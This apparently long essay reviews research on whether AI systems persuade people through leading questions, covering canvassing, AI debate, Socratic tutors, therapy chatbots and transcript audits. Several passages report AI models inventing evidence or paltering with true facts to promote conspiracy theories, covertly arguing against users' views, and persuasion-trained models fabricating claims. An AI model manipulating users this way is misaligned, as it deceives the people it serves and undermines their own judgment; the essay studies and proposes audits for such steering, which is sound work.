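Questions may put an AI at a disadvantage by taking the place of facts. *Listen for a Change?*, a 2025 field experiment by Erik Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, tested whether listening helps human persuaders who have time to both listen and make their case. Trained canvassers talked to people about unauthorised immigrants, varying whether they told a persuasive story and whether they listened without judgment. The story changed attitudes whether or not the canvasser listened. Listening improved people's opinion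 of the canvasser but did not make the story more persuasive.

Given that result, the exchange of stories in the earlier canvassing experiments perhaps helped because voters heard a story, not because somebody listened to theirs. Being listened to may also lead users to like and trust an AI without changing their opinions any further.

This experiment with canvassers showed that attentive listening alone adds little to persuasion, but it did not show how much a slanted choice of questions would add. A good listener lets people talk about whatever is on their minds, which may well be the reasons for their current view, while a motivational interviewer uses the answers to choose what to ask next.

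### What AI gives up when it asks

Work on expert persuaders gives another reason to expect an AI interviewer to be weaker than an AI advocate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AIs with competitive debaters, including four world champions. Even after the debaters had trained against it, the AI was 4.1 points more persuasive. The researchers then limited another AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, about 55 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once. This AI had a 0.0-point advantage over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims in each conversation, compared with about 37 without the limits.

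The AI's advantage therefore came from how much it could say, but a motivational interviewer says little. An AI in that role would ask a short question, such as "What would be different if you drank less?", and then wait while the person thinks and types. It may still be cheaper than a human interviewer and available all night, but there is no evidence yet that it would be more persuasive.

The human persuaders in the same research could choose their own methods. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied more on facts. This comparison is limited because the persuaders described their own methods and the category combines questions with storytelling. They may also have turned to questions when a conversation was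 going badly.

### The 45% success rate

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure that seems to suggest an AI's questions are highly persuasive. The study had 266 American participants. Most debated a controversial topic with a version of GPT-4o that opposed their view, and the rest read a written statement instead. The researchers used another model to label the tactics in each message. The AI's most common tactic was to ask probing questions, such as what the person thought about some aspect of the topic, and these had a "45% success rate in shifting human stances".

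The 45% figure is the share of messages containing a probing question that came just before a message in which the person's stance appeared to shift, not the share of people who changed their minds when the AI asked a question. Jiang and colleagues counted only the 73 people, out of 166 in the final sample, who reported a different opinion at the end. Among people selected because they had changed their minds, any common tactic will often appear just before a change. Logical arguments scored 50% on the same measure.

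The labels add more uncertainty. Moves towards the AI's position and moves away from it both counted as shifts. The model that assigned the tactic labels was about 73% accurate when a human checked a sample. One message could also contain both an argument and a question, so the researchers couldn't tell which one the person was responding to.

Over the whole conversation, people who talked to the AI did not change their opinions detectably more than people who only read the statement. The AI's stance changed much more, moving by over a point on a five-point scale by the end, usually towards the person's view. It was meant to argue the other side, but the more reasons people gave, the more there was for it to agree with. An AI interviewer that drifts like this would end up drawing out reasons for what the person already believed.

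One exchange in the study shows how a question can build on a claim. In a debate about checking people's ages online, the AI said that using an independent organisation could build trust, then asked what criteria the person would consider essential when choosing one. The person listed several, including that it should be non-profit and non-partisan, and became more favourable to age checks. The AI's question assumed that somebody would choose an organisation, and the person filled in the details. This may be an example of self-persuasion, but the person might equally have changed their view because the AI had just made a reasonable suggestion.

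### Outside politics, and outside the survey

These experiments all used brief conversations with strangers, most of them paid to take part, which probably makes AI persuasion look stronger than it would be elsewhere. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for their own purposes. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation held as part of a survey. People rarely ask a chatbot about basic income, so a hidden AI that asked leading questions instead of making arguments would also have few chances to persuade them.

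Short experiments could also underestimate the effect of questions. Miller and Rollnick's method relies on a relationship that develops over an hour or several sessions, and Aronson thought that people's own reasons change them for longer than other people's reasons do. Argyle and colleagues measured attitudes right after a chat of a few minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people five to ten months after an AI had argued with them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI interviewer with a smaller initial effect could eventually have the larger one if its effect faded more slowly, but no one has tracked both effects for long enough to find out.

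How well a strategy works also depends on whether the goal is to change people's attitudes or their actions. Counsellors want Tom to drink less, not just to disapprove of drinking. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested eight strategies for getting British adults to sign real petitions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. The information strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but the least effective at producing signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Getting people to plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6.

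Those strategies resemble the end of a motivational interview, when the counsellor asks Tom what he will do on Friday night. They also worked mainly on people who already supported the cause, who resemble Tom more than the opponents in Argyle's experiments do. Questions did poorly at changing political attitudes, but the same may not be true of changing what people do when they are already half persuaded. The comparison is loose, because the AI could also argue under these strategies, and all eight strategies had fairly similar effects.

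An AI can also rely more on facts when it argues about politics than when it discusses a personal decision. Most people know little about the economics of immigration, so an AI can tell them something new in every message. Dana knows far more about her job than any AI does. An AI that tried to give her 25 facts about her evenings would soon run out, but it could ask her 25 questions about them. The political experiments therefore provide the least evidence about personal conversations like hers, where leading questions would have the most material to draw on.

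### The comparison nobody has made

To learn whether asking is less persuasive than telling, researchers would have to compare AIs that bring up the same points. In the existing trials, the AI that asks and the AI that tells bring up different ones. Argyle's interviewer was instructed not to introduce arguments, while the direct persuader could introduce any argument. If people changed their views more with the persuader, the reason may have been the arguments themselves or the fact that it stated them outright.

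The closest recent trial removed facts from an AI's attempts to persuade people but did not replace them with questions. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied 2,193 Americans, most of whom discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that tried to change their minds. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI was still effective when they announced its aim beforehand, framed the exchange as a debate, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the whole conversation with one message. It became substantially less effective only when they told it to persuade without evidence or arguments.

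This is strong evidence that such conversations persuade people mainly through facts, but we can learn little from it about leading questions, because no group met an AI that questioned people about the weak points of their theory. The AI without facts still told people that their theory was false, and had to rely on things like rapport and storytelling. The finding about announcing the aim conflicts with the evidence that disclosure reduces persuasion on policy issues. One possible reason is that people can judge evidence about a conspiracy theory without caring much who supplies it.

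A smaller part of the experiment directly concerns self-persuasion. Before the conversation, everyone wrote down the evidence for their theory. Most rated their belief afterward, but one group of 137 rated it first. If writing down the evidence had greatly strengthened people's belief, the AI would have seemed less effective in that group, because their belief would have risen between the first rating and the conversation. Costello and colleagues found no substantial difference, but they had planned the group sizes to detect a halving of the AI's effect, so they could have missed a modest amount of self-persuasion.

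No published trial appears to have compared leading questions with claims that have the same content. A trial could do this by writing each of several arguments for admitting more immigrants as both a claim and a leading question. An AI could tell one group that farms would struggle to harvest their crops without immigrant workers, and ask another, "How would farms harvest their crops without immigrant workers?" Both versions raise the same problem, but the question leaves people to work out what follows. A third group could get an open question about how immigration affects farms. If the leading question changed people's views as much as the claim did, the advantage of AIs that supply facts would come from raising the information, not from stating it as a claim. If it changed them less than the claim but more than the open question, part of the effect would depend on the AI stating the answer.

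## Socratic questioning in teaching, therapy and AI assistants

Teachers and therapists have long used leading questions to help people think, and they often trace the method to Socrates. In Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates questions an enslaved boy until the boy solves a geometry problem, though he has never studied geometry. Socrates insists throughout that he isn't teaching the boy anything.

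### The geometry lesson

Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet, so its area is four square feet. He asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy says four feet, twice as long. Socrates draws that square, and the boy can see that it holds four copies of the original, so its area is sixteen square feet instead of eight. Socrates then gets him to agree that the right length must be between two and four feet. The boy guesses three, works out that this gives nine square feet, and admits he doesn't know the answer.

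Socrates starts again. He adds three identical squares to the original to make one large square, then draws a diagonal across each of the four so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square. Each diagonal cuts a square of four square feet into two halves of two square feet. The tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is eight square feet. Its side is the length the boy was looking for, the diagonal of the original square, which is about 2.83 feet.

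One could easily object that Socrates supplied the answer. He drew the diagonals and asked whether each one cut its square in two, which left the boy little to do but agree. In this part, the boy mostly answers yes or gives a simple count. Socrates then credits him with the result, saying "according to you, Meno's boy", much as an AI might present its own summary to Dana as her view.

Haslanger's teaching notes, *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, give two possible replies. One is that Socrates offered the boy options, but the boy judged for himself whether each step was correct. The other is that two people who didn't know the answer could have had a similar conversation, so the solution doesn't depend on anyone's authority.

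We can't tell from the boy's words in Plato's *Meno* whether he was judging or just agreeing. He was enslaved and his master was watching, so he had reasons to say yes. But this matters less because he could check the answers against the diagram. Socrates had already led him to one wrong answer, since the boy guessed three feet straight after being asked about a length between two and four. The boy found the mistake by multiplying three by three, and the same calculation would have shown the error if Socrates had tried to pass off three feet as correct. This suggests judging leading questions by whether the person can test the conclusion without the questioner.

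Even then, Socrates compares the boy's new opinions to a dream and says the boy will understand them properly only after answering the same questions many times and in different forms.

Meno, the boy's master, has no diagram to help him when Socrates questions him about virtue. He proposes that virtue is desiring fine things and being able to get them. Over the next few questions, Socrates replaces "fine" with "good" and "desiring" with "wanting", then tells Meno he said that virtue is wanting good things. According to the notes to the translation on MIT OpenCourseWare, Meno never said this, and Socrates "played a kind of trick" on him by relying on a Greek word that can mean either morally bad or simply bad. Meno goes along with almost all of it. He could object, but he has nothing to count or measure that would show him the words have changed.

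### Changing minds or guiding discovery

Socratic questioning in therapy is usually closer to Socrates' questioning of Meno than to his questioning of the boy. In cognitive therapy, which helps people examine the thoughts behind their distress, a client may believe that he is a failure, and no diagram can show whether he is right. In a 1993 lecture, *Socratic Questioning: Changing Minds or Guiding Discovery?*, the psychologist Christine Padesky argued that therapists used Socratic questions for two different purposes. Some already knew what the client should conclude and asked questions to get him there. Others practised guided discovery, in which the therapist's questions help the client reach a conclusion that the therapist has not fixed in advance. Padesky thought that therapists should practise guided discovery.

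Suppose Sam, who is depressed and recently divorced, tells his therapist, "I've failed my kids." A therapist who wants to change his mind might ask, "Who drove them to school every day last week?" When Sam says that he did, the therapist asks, "Would a father who had failed them do that?" Sam says, "I suppose not." He has given the answer the therapist wanted, and he may believe it for an hour or two.

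A therapist who wants to guide discovery might ask Sam what happened this week to make him think so. Sam says he missed his daughter's recital. When the therapist asks how that happened, he remembers that she had told him the date twice while he was looking at his phone. The therapist repeats this, along with the school runs he mentioned earlier, and asks, "What do you make of all that together?" Sam thinks about it and says, "I'm there, but I'm not listening." The therapist had not planned this conclusion, which is less comforting than "I suppose not" but gives Sam something to change.

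The second conversation roughly follows the stages that Padesky recommended: asking for information, listening, summarising, and then asking the client to put the information together. She also said that the client should already know enough to answer the questions, and that they should draw his attention to something relevant he has been overlooking.

Guided discovery still involves some steering. The therapist chose to ask about the recital, and cognitive therapists generally expect a depressed person's view of himself to be too harsh. The conclusion is open, but the therapist's training makes some conclusions more likely than others. Therapists can reduce this influence by asking clients to test their conclusions between sessions. Sam could put his phone away at dinner for a week and see whether his daughter talks to him more. This would give him evidence that doesn't depend on his therapist's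 opinion.

There is some evidence that Socratic questioning helps people with depression. In 2015, Braun, Strunk and two colleagues published a study of 55 depressed adults who had a 16-week course of cognitive therapy. Observers rated how much each therapist used Socratic questioning in the first three sessions, and the researchers compared sessions with the same client. When a therapist used it one standard deviation more than usual for that client, the client's score at the next session was 1.51 points lower on a 63-point depression scale. The link remained after the researchers accounted for how well client and therapist worked together.

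Comparing each client with himself rules out the possibility that therapists ask more questions of people who are likely to recover anyway. But the researchers did not assign therapists to ask more or fewer questions. A therapist may ask more in a session when the client arrives with more energy to answer, and that client may already be improving. The effect is small for a single session, and it does not settle Padesky's argument, because a client can feel better whether he adopts his therapist's conclusion or reaches his own.

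Developers are now trying to make AI therapists ask more of these questions. *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that chooses a strategy for each reply, such as questioning or reassurance, and then a type of Socratic question, before a language model writes the reply to fit. When the researchers generated questions to train the system, they avoided directive phrases such as "you should" but also scored the questions on how well they guided the client. A question can therefore sound open while following a plan the client doesn't see. The researchers judged the system by human ratings and by measures such as how closely its replies matched reference texts, which don't show whether patients recover.

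### AI tutors that know the answer

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with AI questions, which used a task with right answers. Just over 200 people judged whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. Some got no help, some read an AI's explanation of the reasoning, and others got similar information as a question. For example, if a statement were that a city must be dangerous because a tourist was robbed there, the explanation might be that one robbery doesn't prove a city is dangerous, while the question might be, "If one tourist was robbed, does it follow that the whole city is dangerous?"

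According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, people who got questions from an AI identified flawed statements more accurately than people in either of the other groups. They also became keener to check information against other sources. The experiment presented similar content as claims and as questions, which is close to the comparison missing from research on political persuasion. But it measured how accurately people judged arguments, not whether their opinions on the topics changed. The AI was also always right, so the experiment did not show whether questions can mislead people as effectively as they can correct them.

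Recent trials have tested whether questions also help people learn. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) recruited 400 American adults who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem. Each person practised on three similar problems. After each attempt, they received the correct answer alone, a general explanation, an explanation that also covered their own mistake, or a chat with a Socratic AI tutor that had the answer but was instructed to withhold it.

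In one problem, a rectangular yard has sides *x* and *y*, a ten-foot gate in one of the *x* sides, and 500 feet of fencing. A participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant replied 2*x* + 2*y*. When the tutor asked how the gate would change this, the participant removed a whole side. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or "just a 10-foot section", and how to write the length with only the opening subtracted. The participant correctly answered 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

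The tutor's last question gave away nearly as much of the answer as Socrates' diagonal did. But the participant could check the answer with any suitable numbers. If *x* is 100 and *y* is 155, the four sides need 100, 90, 155 and 155 feet of fence, a total of 500 feet. The original equation includes only 410 of those feet.

The tutor got people to the right answer after 64% of their mistakes. In a test of harder versions of the practised problems straight after the session, people who had used the tutor scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than people who had read explanations. This difference was only just statistically significant, and there was no difference on two questions that went beyond what they had practised. Tutoring also took nearly twice as long, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time on each problem. People found tutoring less frustrating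 than reading explanations, although Asher and colleagues had expected it to be more of a burden and to have no benefit.

Results from schools are less clear. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of an AI that drafted Socratic messages for 165 British pupils learning mathematics. A human tutor checked each message before the pupil saw it. After a session with the AI, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. The estimated difference ranged from 1.4 points in favour of the human tutors to 12.4 points in favour of the AI. Since the human tutors also had live conversations with pupils, the trial doesn't isolate the effect of asking questions.

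*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In some grades, students in remedial mathematics used Khan Academy, a practice website, with an AI tutor called Khanmigo that asked guiding questions instead of giving answers. Their test scores rose 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than those of students in the usual remedial lessons, about the gain other research would predict from Khan Academy without the AI. The median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

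One remedy is to start the help automatically after a mistake, as Asher and colleagues did. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built AI help into practice in this way and found marginally significant gains on a delayed test, mainly on material the students had practised. Questions may well help people learn a skill, but only if people answer them, and the benefit so far seems narrow.

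A tutor's success is also easy to define in a way that has little to do with understanding. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) describes a method of training an AI to tutor primary-school science. A second AI plays the child, and the tutor succeeds if the child states the target concept within four turns without the tutor giving away its keywords. That makes sense for a concept like evaporation, but if the target were "I should leave my job", the same method would train an AI to get Dana to say it first.

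### AI assistants for open decisions

Researchers have also built assistants that ask questions about decisions with no right answer. In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) had 80 people consider whether professional success or work-life balance should matter more to them over the next five years. One group wrote down their thoughts alone. The others talked to a chatbot that only asked questions, only gave advice, or did both.

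People whose chatbot did both discussed significantly more reasons and strategies than people in any other group, according to raters who didn't know who was in which group. Some people who got only questions said the questions were hard to answer or didn't lead anywhere. No one could mark the decision right or wrong, so the study did not measure accuracy or learning. The outcome was also a weak measure of independent thought, because raters counted strategies that came up in the conversation, and a chatbot that offered advice could raise the count by giving people more to discuss. The raters did not assess whether the reasons favoured one side. People in all four groups gave similar ratings of how deeply they had thought.

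Park and colleagues then released a version for people considering research careers, in which each chatbot drew on the work and advice of a particular professor. Across 223 conversations, 116 of users' 179 ratings were positive. These ratings measure satisfaction, and people who stopped using the chatbot early may not have given one. The researchers say they adopted a "saying-is-believing" approach because getting people to champion an idea makes it more persuasive. They use the term more broadly than the memory effect in the experiments about Michael. They wanted users to engage more with their own research interests. That goal seems harmless, but the researchers relied on self-persuasion to achieve it.

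*Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (Chen, Molnar and colleagues, 2025) compared questions with advice for university teachers. Forty-one instructors each discussed a teaching problem with two chatbots for ten minutes. They wrote an average of 179 words to the one that asked Socratic questions and 107 to the one that gave suggestions. More of them preferred the chatbot that gave suggestions (21 against 13), but more said the Socratic one had taught them something (18 against 13). The study did not measure whether their teaching improved. The two chatbots also ran on different language models, so the style of conversation may not explain every difference.

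The same instructors brought the same problems to a Socratic chatbot and to one that gave suggestions, but the Socratic conversations covered fewer themes. Nearly two-thirds of their content fell under one theme, which combined classroom practice with getting students to recall what they had learned. Chen and colleagues had trained the Socratic model on invented dialogues based on two popular teaching handbooks, so its questions may have reflected the handbooks' priorities. If so, instructors spent most of their time on a subject the training material favoured, while feeling that they were reflecting on their own teaching.

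Smaller studies often examine only whether users are satisfied. Nahar (2025) interviewed 14 business students about a chatbot that gave Socratic feedback on their coursework. The students found the chatbot useful but preferred feedback from their tutors. Dana might be just as satisfied with questions that had steered her towards resigning, so we can't tell from users' satisfaction whether an assistant has been fair to both sides.

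### Why leading questions are easiest to defend in a lesson

Whether a leading question is acceptable depends on the situation. In some conversations, the questioner knows an answer that the other person can check. In others, there is no right answer, but the other person has chosen a goal. When the question is whether Dana should resign, there may be no answer to check and no chosen goal.

Leading questions are easiest to defend when the person can check the answer. If a tutor steers a student towards the wrong equation in a problem about fencing, the student can see that the lengths don't add up. The student also usually knows that the tutor has an answer in mind, and has come to learn how to find it. Even if no student complains, researchers can compare test scores to find out whether a tutor's questions are misleading.

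The person has to be able to check, though. The witnesses in the robbery experiment answered questions about facts, but they couldn't rewatch the video.

If someone has chosen a goal, an AI can reasonably ask questions that lead towards it. A student who wants to revise every evening has little reason to object if an AI asks, "What would make it easier to start at seven?", and she can tell by Friday whether the conversation helped. Motivational interviewing is also easiest to justify when the client has asked for help to change. But someone who chooses a goal hasn't agreed to every conclusion that might help them reach it. Sam wants to be less depressed, so his therapist has reason to ask about his thoughts, but not to decide in advance what he should think of himself as a father.

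When a question is contested and the person hasn't chosen a goal, the direction of a leading question can come only from the questioner. Dana asked whether to leave, so an AI can't defend "What is staying costing you?" by saying it is helping her leave. She also has no answer to check its questions against. Guided discovery suits her situation better, because the AI can ask about both sides and then let her decide how they fit together.

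An AI may be able to get people to consider both sides without asking direct questions. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* (2024) reports an experiment in which 300 people in Japan used chatbots to form opinions on topics from school debating competitions. One chatbot ended its overview of a topic by mentioning that some people would be in favour and others against, without giving their reasons. Its users asked more questions than users of an ordinary chatbot, and tended to write longer opinions that covered more perspectives. The study did not measure whether they reached better conclusions.

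These situations can overlap. Danry and colleagues asked people about the logic of arguments on divisive topics, so the topics were contested but each question had a right answer. An AI could ask only about flawed arguments for admitting more immigrants and skip equally flawed arguments against it. Every question would be fair and the user could check each one, but she might still end up opposed to immigration because she had examined a series of bad arguments for it.

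This is a problem for the reply that Socrates' boy judged every step himself. In geometry, correct steps are enough, because nothing else about the square could change the result. But Dana could agree with every step of a conversation about her missed dinners, evening course and lost promotion, and still reach a different conclusion once someone mentioned her pension. She also needs to check what the questions left out.

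### When a plain answer is more honest

An AI that asks balanced questions but refuses to state a view can also mislead people. Suppose a man asks whether he can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. If the AI responds by asking what he thinks the risks are, it makes a dangerous combination sound like a matter of opinion. He needs to hear that taking the two together can cause serious bleeding.

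The same applies to facts that bear on a personal decision. If the AI knows that Dana's office is about to close, it should tell her instead of asking, "How secure do you feel in your job?" After nine years there, she might reasonably say that she feels very secure.

People who want an answer may also find questions evasive. One user of the research-careers chatbot wanted to know whether a professor's interests matched theirs and asked, "Why do you keep asking me questions?" The British tutors edited or rewrote about a quarter of the AI's messages, most often to change the pace so that pupils wouldn't get exasperated. One tutor said that pupils who had already solved a problem wanted to move on while the AI was still asking why their answer was right.

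A tutor has a good reason to withhold the answer, since the student is there to learn how to find it. The tutor also withholds it openly, because everyone knows that an answer exists. The tutor that Asher and colleagues tested stated the correct equation if the person hadn't found it after six replies. If an assistant has already concluded that Dana should leave but asks questions as if it had no view, it is hiding something she would want to know when judging those questions.

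But a plain answer may influence Dana more than questions would, going by the political trials. She may also accept a recommendation because it sounds knowledgeable and stop thinking about the matter. Sometimes the AI can't know the answer. For example, it can't tell whether dinner with her daughter matters more to Dana than her pension, and it can say so before it asks her.

Most assistants will probably combine questions with advice, and the order may matter. Park and colleagues recommend asking questions first and giving advice once the assistant understands the person's situation. That works well if the questions are balanced. If they favor one side, the advice will seem to confirm a conclusion that Dana reached by herself. An AI that noticed this could tell her, "So far I've mostly asked about the job's downsides, so your answers make leaving look better than it may be. What would you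 miss?"

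## Finding steering in the transcript

Before an AI can tell Dana that it has mostly asked about the job's downsides, it or someone checking it has to go back over the conversation and sort the questions. Researchers have started to audit AI conversations for persuasion, but most of their tools look for statements rather than questions.

### An audit of everyday conversations

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in conversations where nobody had asked the AI to persuade. They took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each of the 40 posts into a one-sentence question. A language model then played a user who asked the question and continued the conversation in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts. Five different models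 served as the AI. The researchers ran every combination of question, style and model both with and without an instruction to be persuasive, which produced 6,000 conversations.

The researchers labelled the AI's replies using an existing list of 40 persuasive techniques, which runs from logical appeals and compliments to threats. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each reply and named up to three prominent techniques. It found at least one in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies it labelled in the ordinary conversations. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of them, and framing, which means stressing the good or bad side of something, in 34.3%. The list also includes encouragement and evidence, and it is hard to write a helpful answer without either, so the high count is not necessarily alarming. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a reply can contain a technique without being persuasive.

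Most questions are labelled Reflective Thinking, the technique of helping people reflect on their own reasons for doing or not doing something. The labelling instructions give the example of an AI asking a smoker, "Is there something specific that's making you think about quitting now?" A motivational interviewer would recognise that as an attempt to draw out change talk. But "What do you enjoy about smoking?" would presumably get the same label, although it invites reasons to keep smoking. The audit can therefore measure how often an AI asks people to reflect, but not whether its questions draw out reasons for or against change.

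About 21% of the AI's ordinary replies used Reflective Thinking, and the share was higher in conversations about mental health. Reflective Thinking was 18.6 percentage points more common in the AI's replies than in 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts. The setting may partly explain that gap, since a commenter writes for many readers and may never get an answer, while a chatbot's user is likely to reply.

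When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, Reflective Thinking fell to 3.7% of replies. The wording probably contributed, because the model had to convince the user "that your answer is correct", which is hard to do without stating an answer. The limit of three labels may have contributed too. Framing rose by 18.4 points and logical appeals by 8.4, so some replies may still have contained questions that were no longer among the three most prominent techniques. Even so, the fall is large enough that a test that orders a model to persuade mostly measures a model that has stopped asking questions, and it could miss an AI that steers people with questions in ordinary use.

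The audit doesn't show that any of the models steer people this way. Gemini's labels are also rough. Its precision was 58.3% on a sample of 53 replies that two human experts had labelled, which suggests that about four in ten of the techniques it named were ones neither expert had marked.

### Nothing to fact-check

An AI that argues makes many factual claims that a fact-checker can check, as the counts from the political trials show. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether requiring accuracy changes how well such an AI persuades. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for it or against it. When GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, it raised belief in the theories by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale.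 When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief by 4.55 points. It remained about as good at talking people out of the theories, lowering belief by 11.0 points with that instruction and 12.9 without it.

Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o did not promote the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that it was paltering, or using true statements to mislead. It could stress the suspicious facts and leave out the context that explained them.

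To measure accuracy, the researchers had one model extract the specific factual claims the AI had stated, leaving out opinions, advice and rhetoric, and had a second model with web access score them. If the AI had asked, "Why did the government hide the spraying programme?", the first model might have extracted nothing, because the question presupposes that the programme existed and that the government hid it, but states neither. Costello and colleagues did allow for this problem when they had models rate participants' social media posts. The models could record that a post worked mainly by raising questions and still score how strongly it supported the theory.

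The instruction to be accurate might work better than the fact-check because it affects what the model writes. It could discourage questions that presuppose a spraying programme that never existed. But the instruction was about arguments, and a model might not apply it to questions. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) examines questions that presuppose misinformation about politicians, which models often fail to challenge. Models might be just as prone to leaving false presuppositions in their own questions, though nobody appears to have tested whether an instruction to be accurate removes them.

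An instruction to be truthful would probably do nothing about questions whose presuppositions are true. "Why did it take decades to release files on Kennedy's assassination?" presupposes only that the release took decades, which it did. An AI could ask five such questions, and none about the evidence against a conspiracy, without breaking the instruction. It could also ask "What is staying costing you?", because almost any job requires a person to give something up. The instruction might stop an AI from inventing a reason for Dana to leave, but it wouldn't make the AI ask about her pension.

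A safety test can also miss questions because of how its designers classify them. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) expanded the same list of techniques to 42 and classified 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. They then trained small models to play the prosecutor in cases from historical London trials, rewarding them only for making an AI judge more inclined to convict. With a sceptical judge, the models went from inventing about one claim per case to more than six. The best remedy combined guidance on acceptable techniques with penalties for misaligned ones.

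Wei and colleagues count Reflective Thinking as aligned, so they would not penalize a leading question unless it also involved something like a false claim or a threat. That makes sense in a trial, where the judge needs evidence and has no reasons of his own to draw out. But an AI trained the same way to influence people like Dana could use one-sided questions without penalty.

### Four things to count

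A better audit would record what each question assumes and which side it helps. Suppose a coder has the transcript of Dana's conversation, in which the AI asks twelve questions and gives one summary. The numbers below are invented.

The coder first lists what each question presupposes. "When did you stop enjoying the work?" presupposes that Dana used to enjoy it and no longer does. For each presupposition, the coder notes whether Dana had already said it, whether it is true (if anyone can tell), and which choice it favours. If four questions assume something bad about the job that Dana never mentioned, and none assumes anything good, the questions are slanted even if all four assumptions are plausible.

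An AI could do some of this work. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) includes one prompt for listing a question's presuppositions and another for judging whether each is true or false. Both would need changing. The first prompt states that every question has at least one presupposition, which could lead a model to find far-fetched ones. The second needs an answer such as "can't tell", because a stranger wouldn't know whether Dana has stopped enjoying her work. Grading how strongly a question assumes something would also help. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) uses a scale for users' questions that starts at neutral, moves to a tentative suggestion, and then to a clear presupposition. On that scale, "How do you feel about the work?" is neutral, "Might you be tired of the work?" is a suggestion, and "When did you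 stop enjoying the work?" is a clear presupposition.

Next, the coder counts the questions that invite reasons for each side, judging each question by what a straightforward answer would contain. "What would you do with your evenings?" invites reasons to leave, "Who would you miss?" invites reasons to stay, and "How long have you worked there?" invites neither. If she finds seven questions for leaving, two for staying and three for neither, the AI has given Dana more than three times as many chances to argue for leaving as for staying.

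The coder then marks each reason Dana volunteered as favouring one side or the other, and checks whether the AI's next message asked for more about it. One conversation contains too few reasons to show much, so she combines the counts from many conversations. If the AI followed up 90 of users' 120 reasons to leave their jobs but only 24 of their 80 reasons to stay, the follow-up rates are 75% and 30%. She compares rates rather than counts because people who dislike their jobs will naturally mention more reasons to leave.

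Finally, she lists Dana's points and marks which ones the AI's summary kept, dropped or strengthened, and what it added. If the summary said that only the pension keeps Dana in her job, the coder would mark her two colleagues as dropped and the word "only" as added. *Mitigating Semantic Drift* (2025) describes a similar check for whole counselling sessions. Human experts rated sessions on six qualities, including how far the counsellor gave the session a direction and respected the client's autonomy. For 34 of the sessions, they then rated AI-written summaries on the same qualities. A difference between the two ratings would show that the summary had misrepresented the character of the session, but not which of the client's reasons it had left out.

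### What counselling researchers already code

Researchers who study motivational interviewing have coded transcripts for direction for years, to find out whether counsellors steer well enough. The most widely used scheme is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code. In *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015) ask coders to take a random 20-minute segment, count certain behaviours, and score the counsellor from 1 to 5 on four scales. One scale measures how actively the counsellor encourages change talk, and another how well she avoids dwelling on sustain talk.

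Both scales come close to the comparison of follow-ups, but counsellors score higher on them for favouring one side. A counsellor who gives equal attention to both sides may get only a 3 for encouraging change talk. To get a 5, she has to make a marked and consistent effort to deepen the client's reasons for change. Coders also have to know the goal before they start, and Dana's assistant isn't supposed to have one. They could adapt the scheme by coding her conversation twice, first as if the goal were leaving and then as if it were staying. An even-handed assistant should get similar scores both times.

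The rest of the scheme fits less well. Coders record no more than one question per turn and don't distinguish between kinds of question, so the seven questions about leaving and the two about staying would be coded the same way. They do count some leading questions as persuasion, such as the manual's example of asking a busy parent how it could hurt to put the children in daycare for a couple of days a week. But Moyers and colleagues deliberately reserve that category mainly for overt attempts, so most of the AI's questions to Dana wouldn't count.

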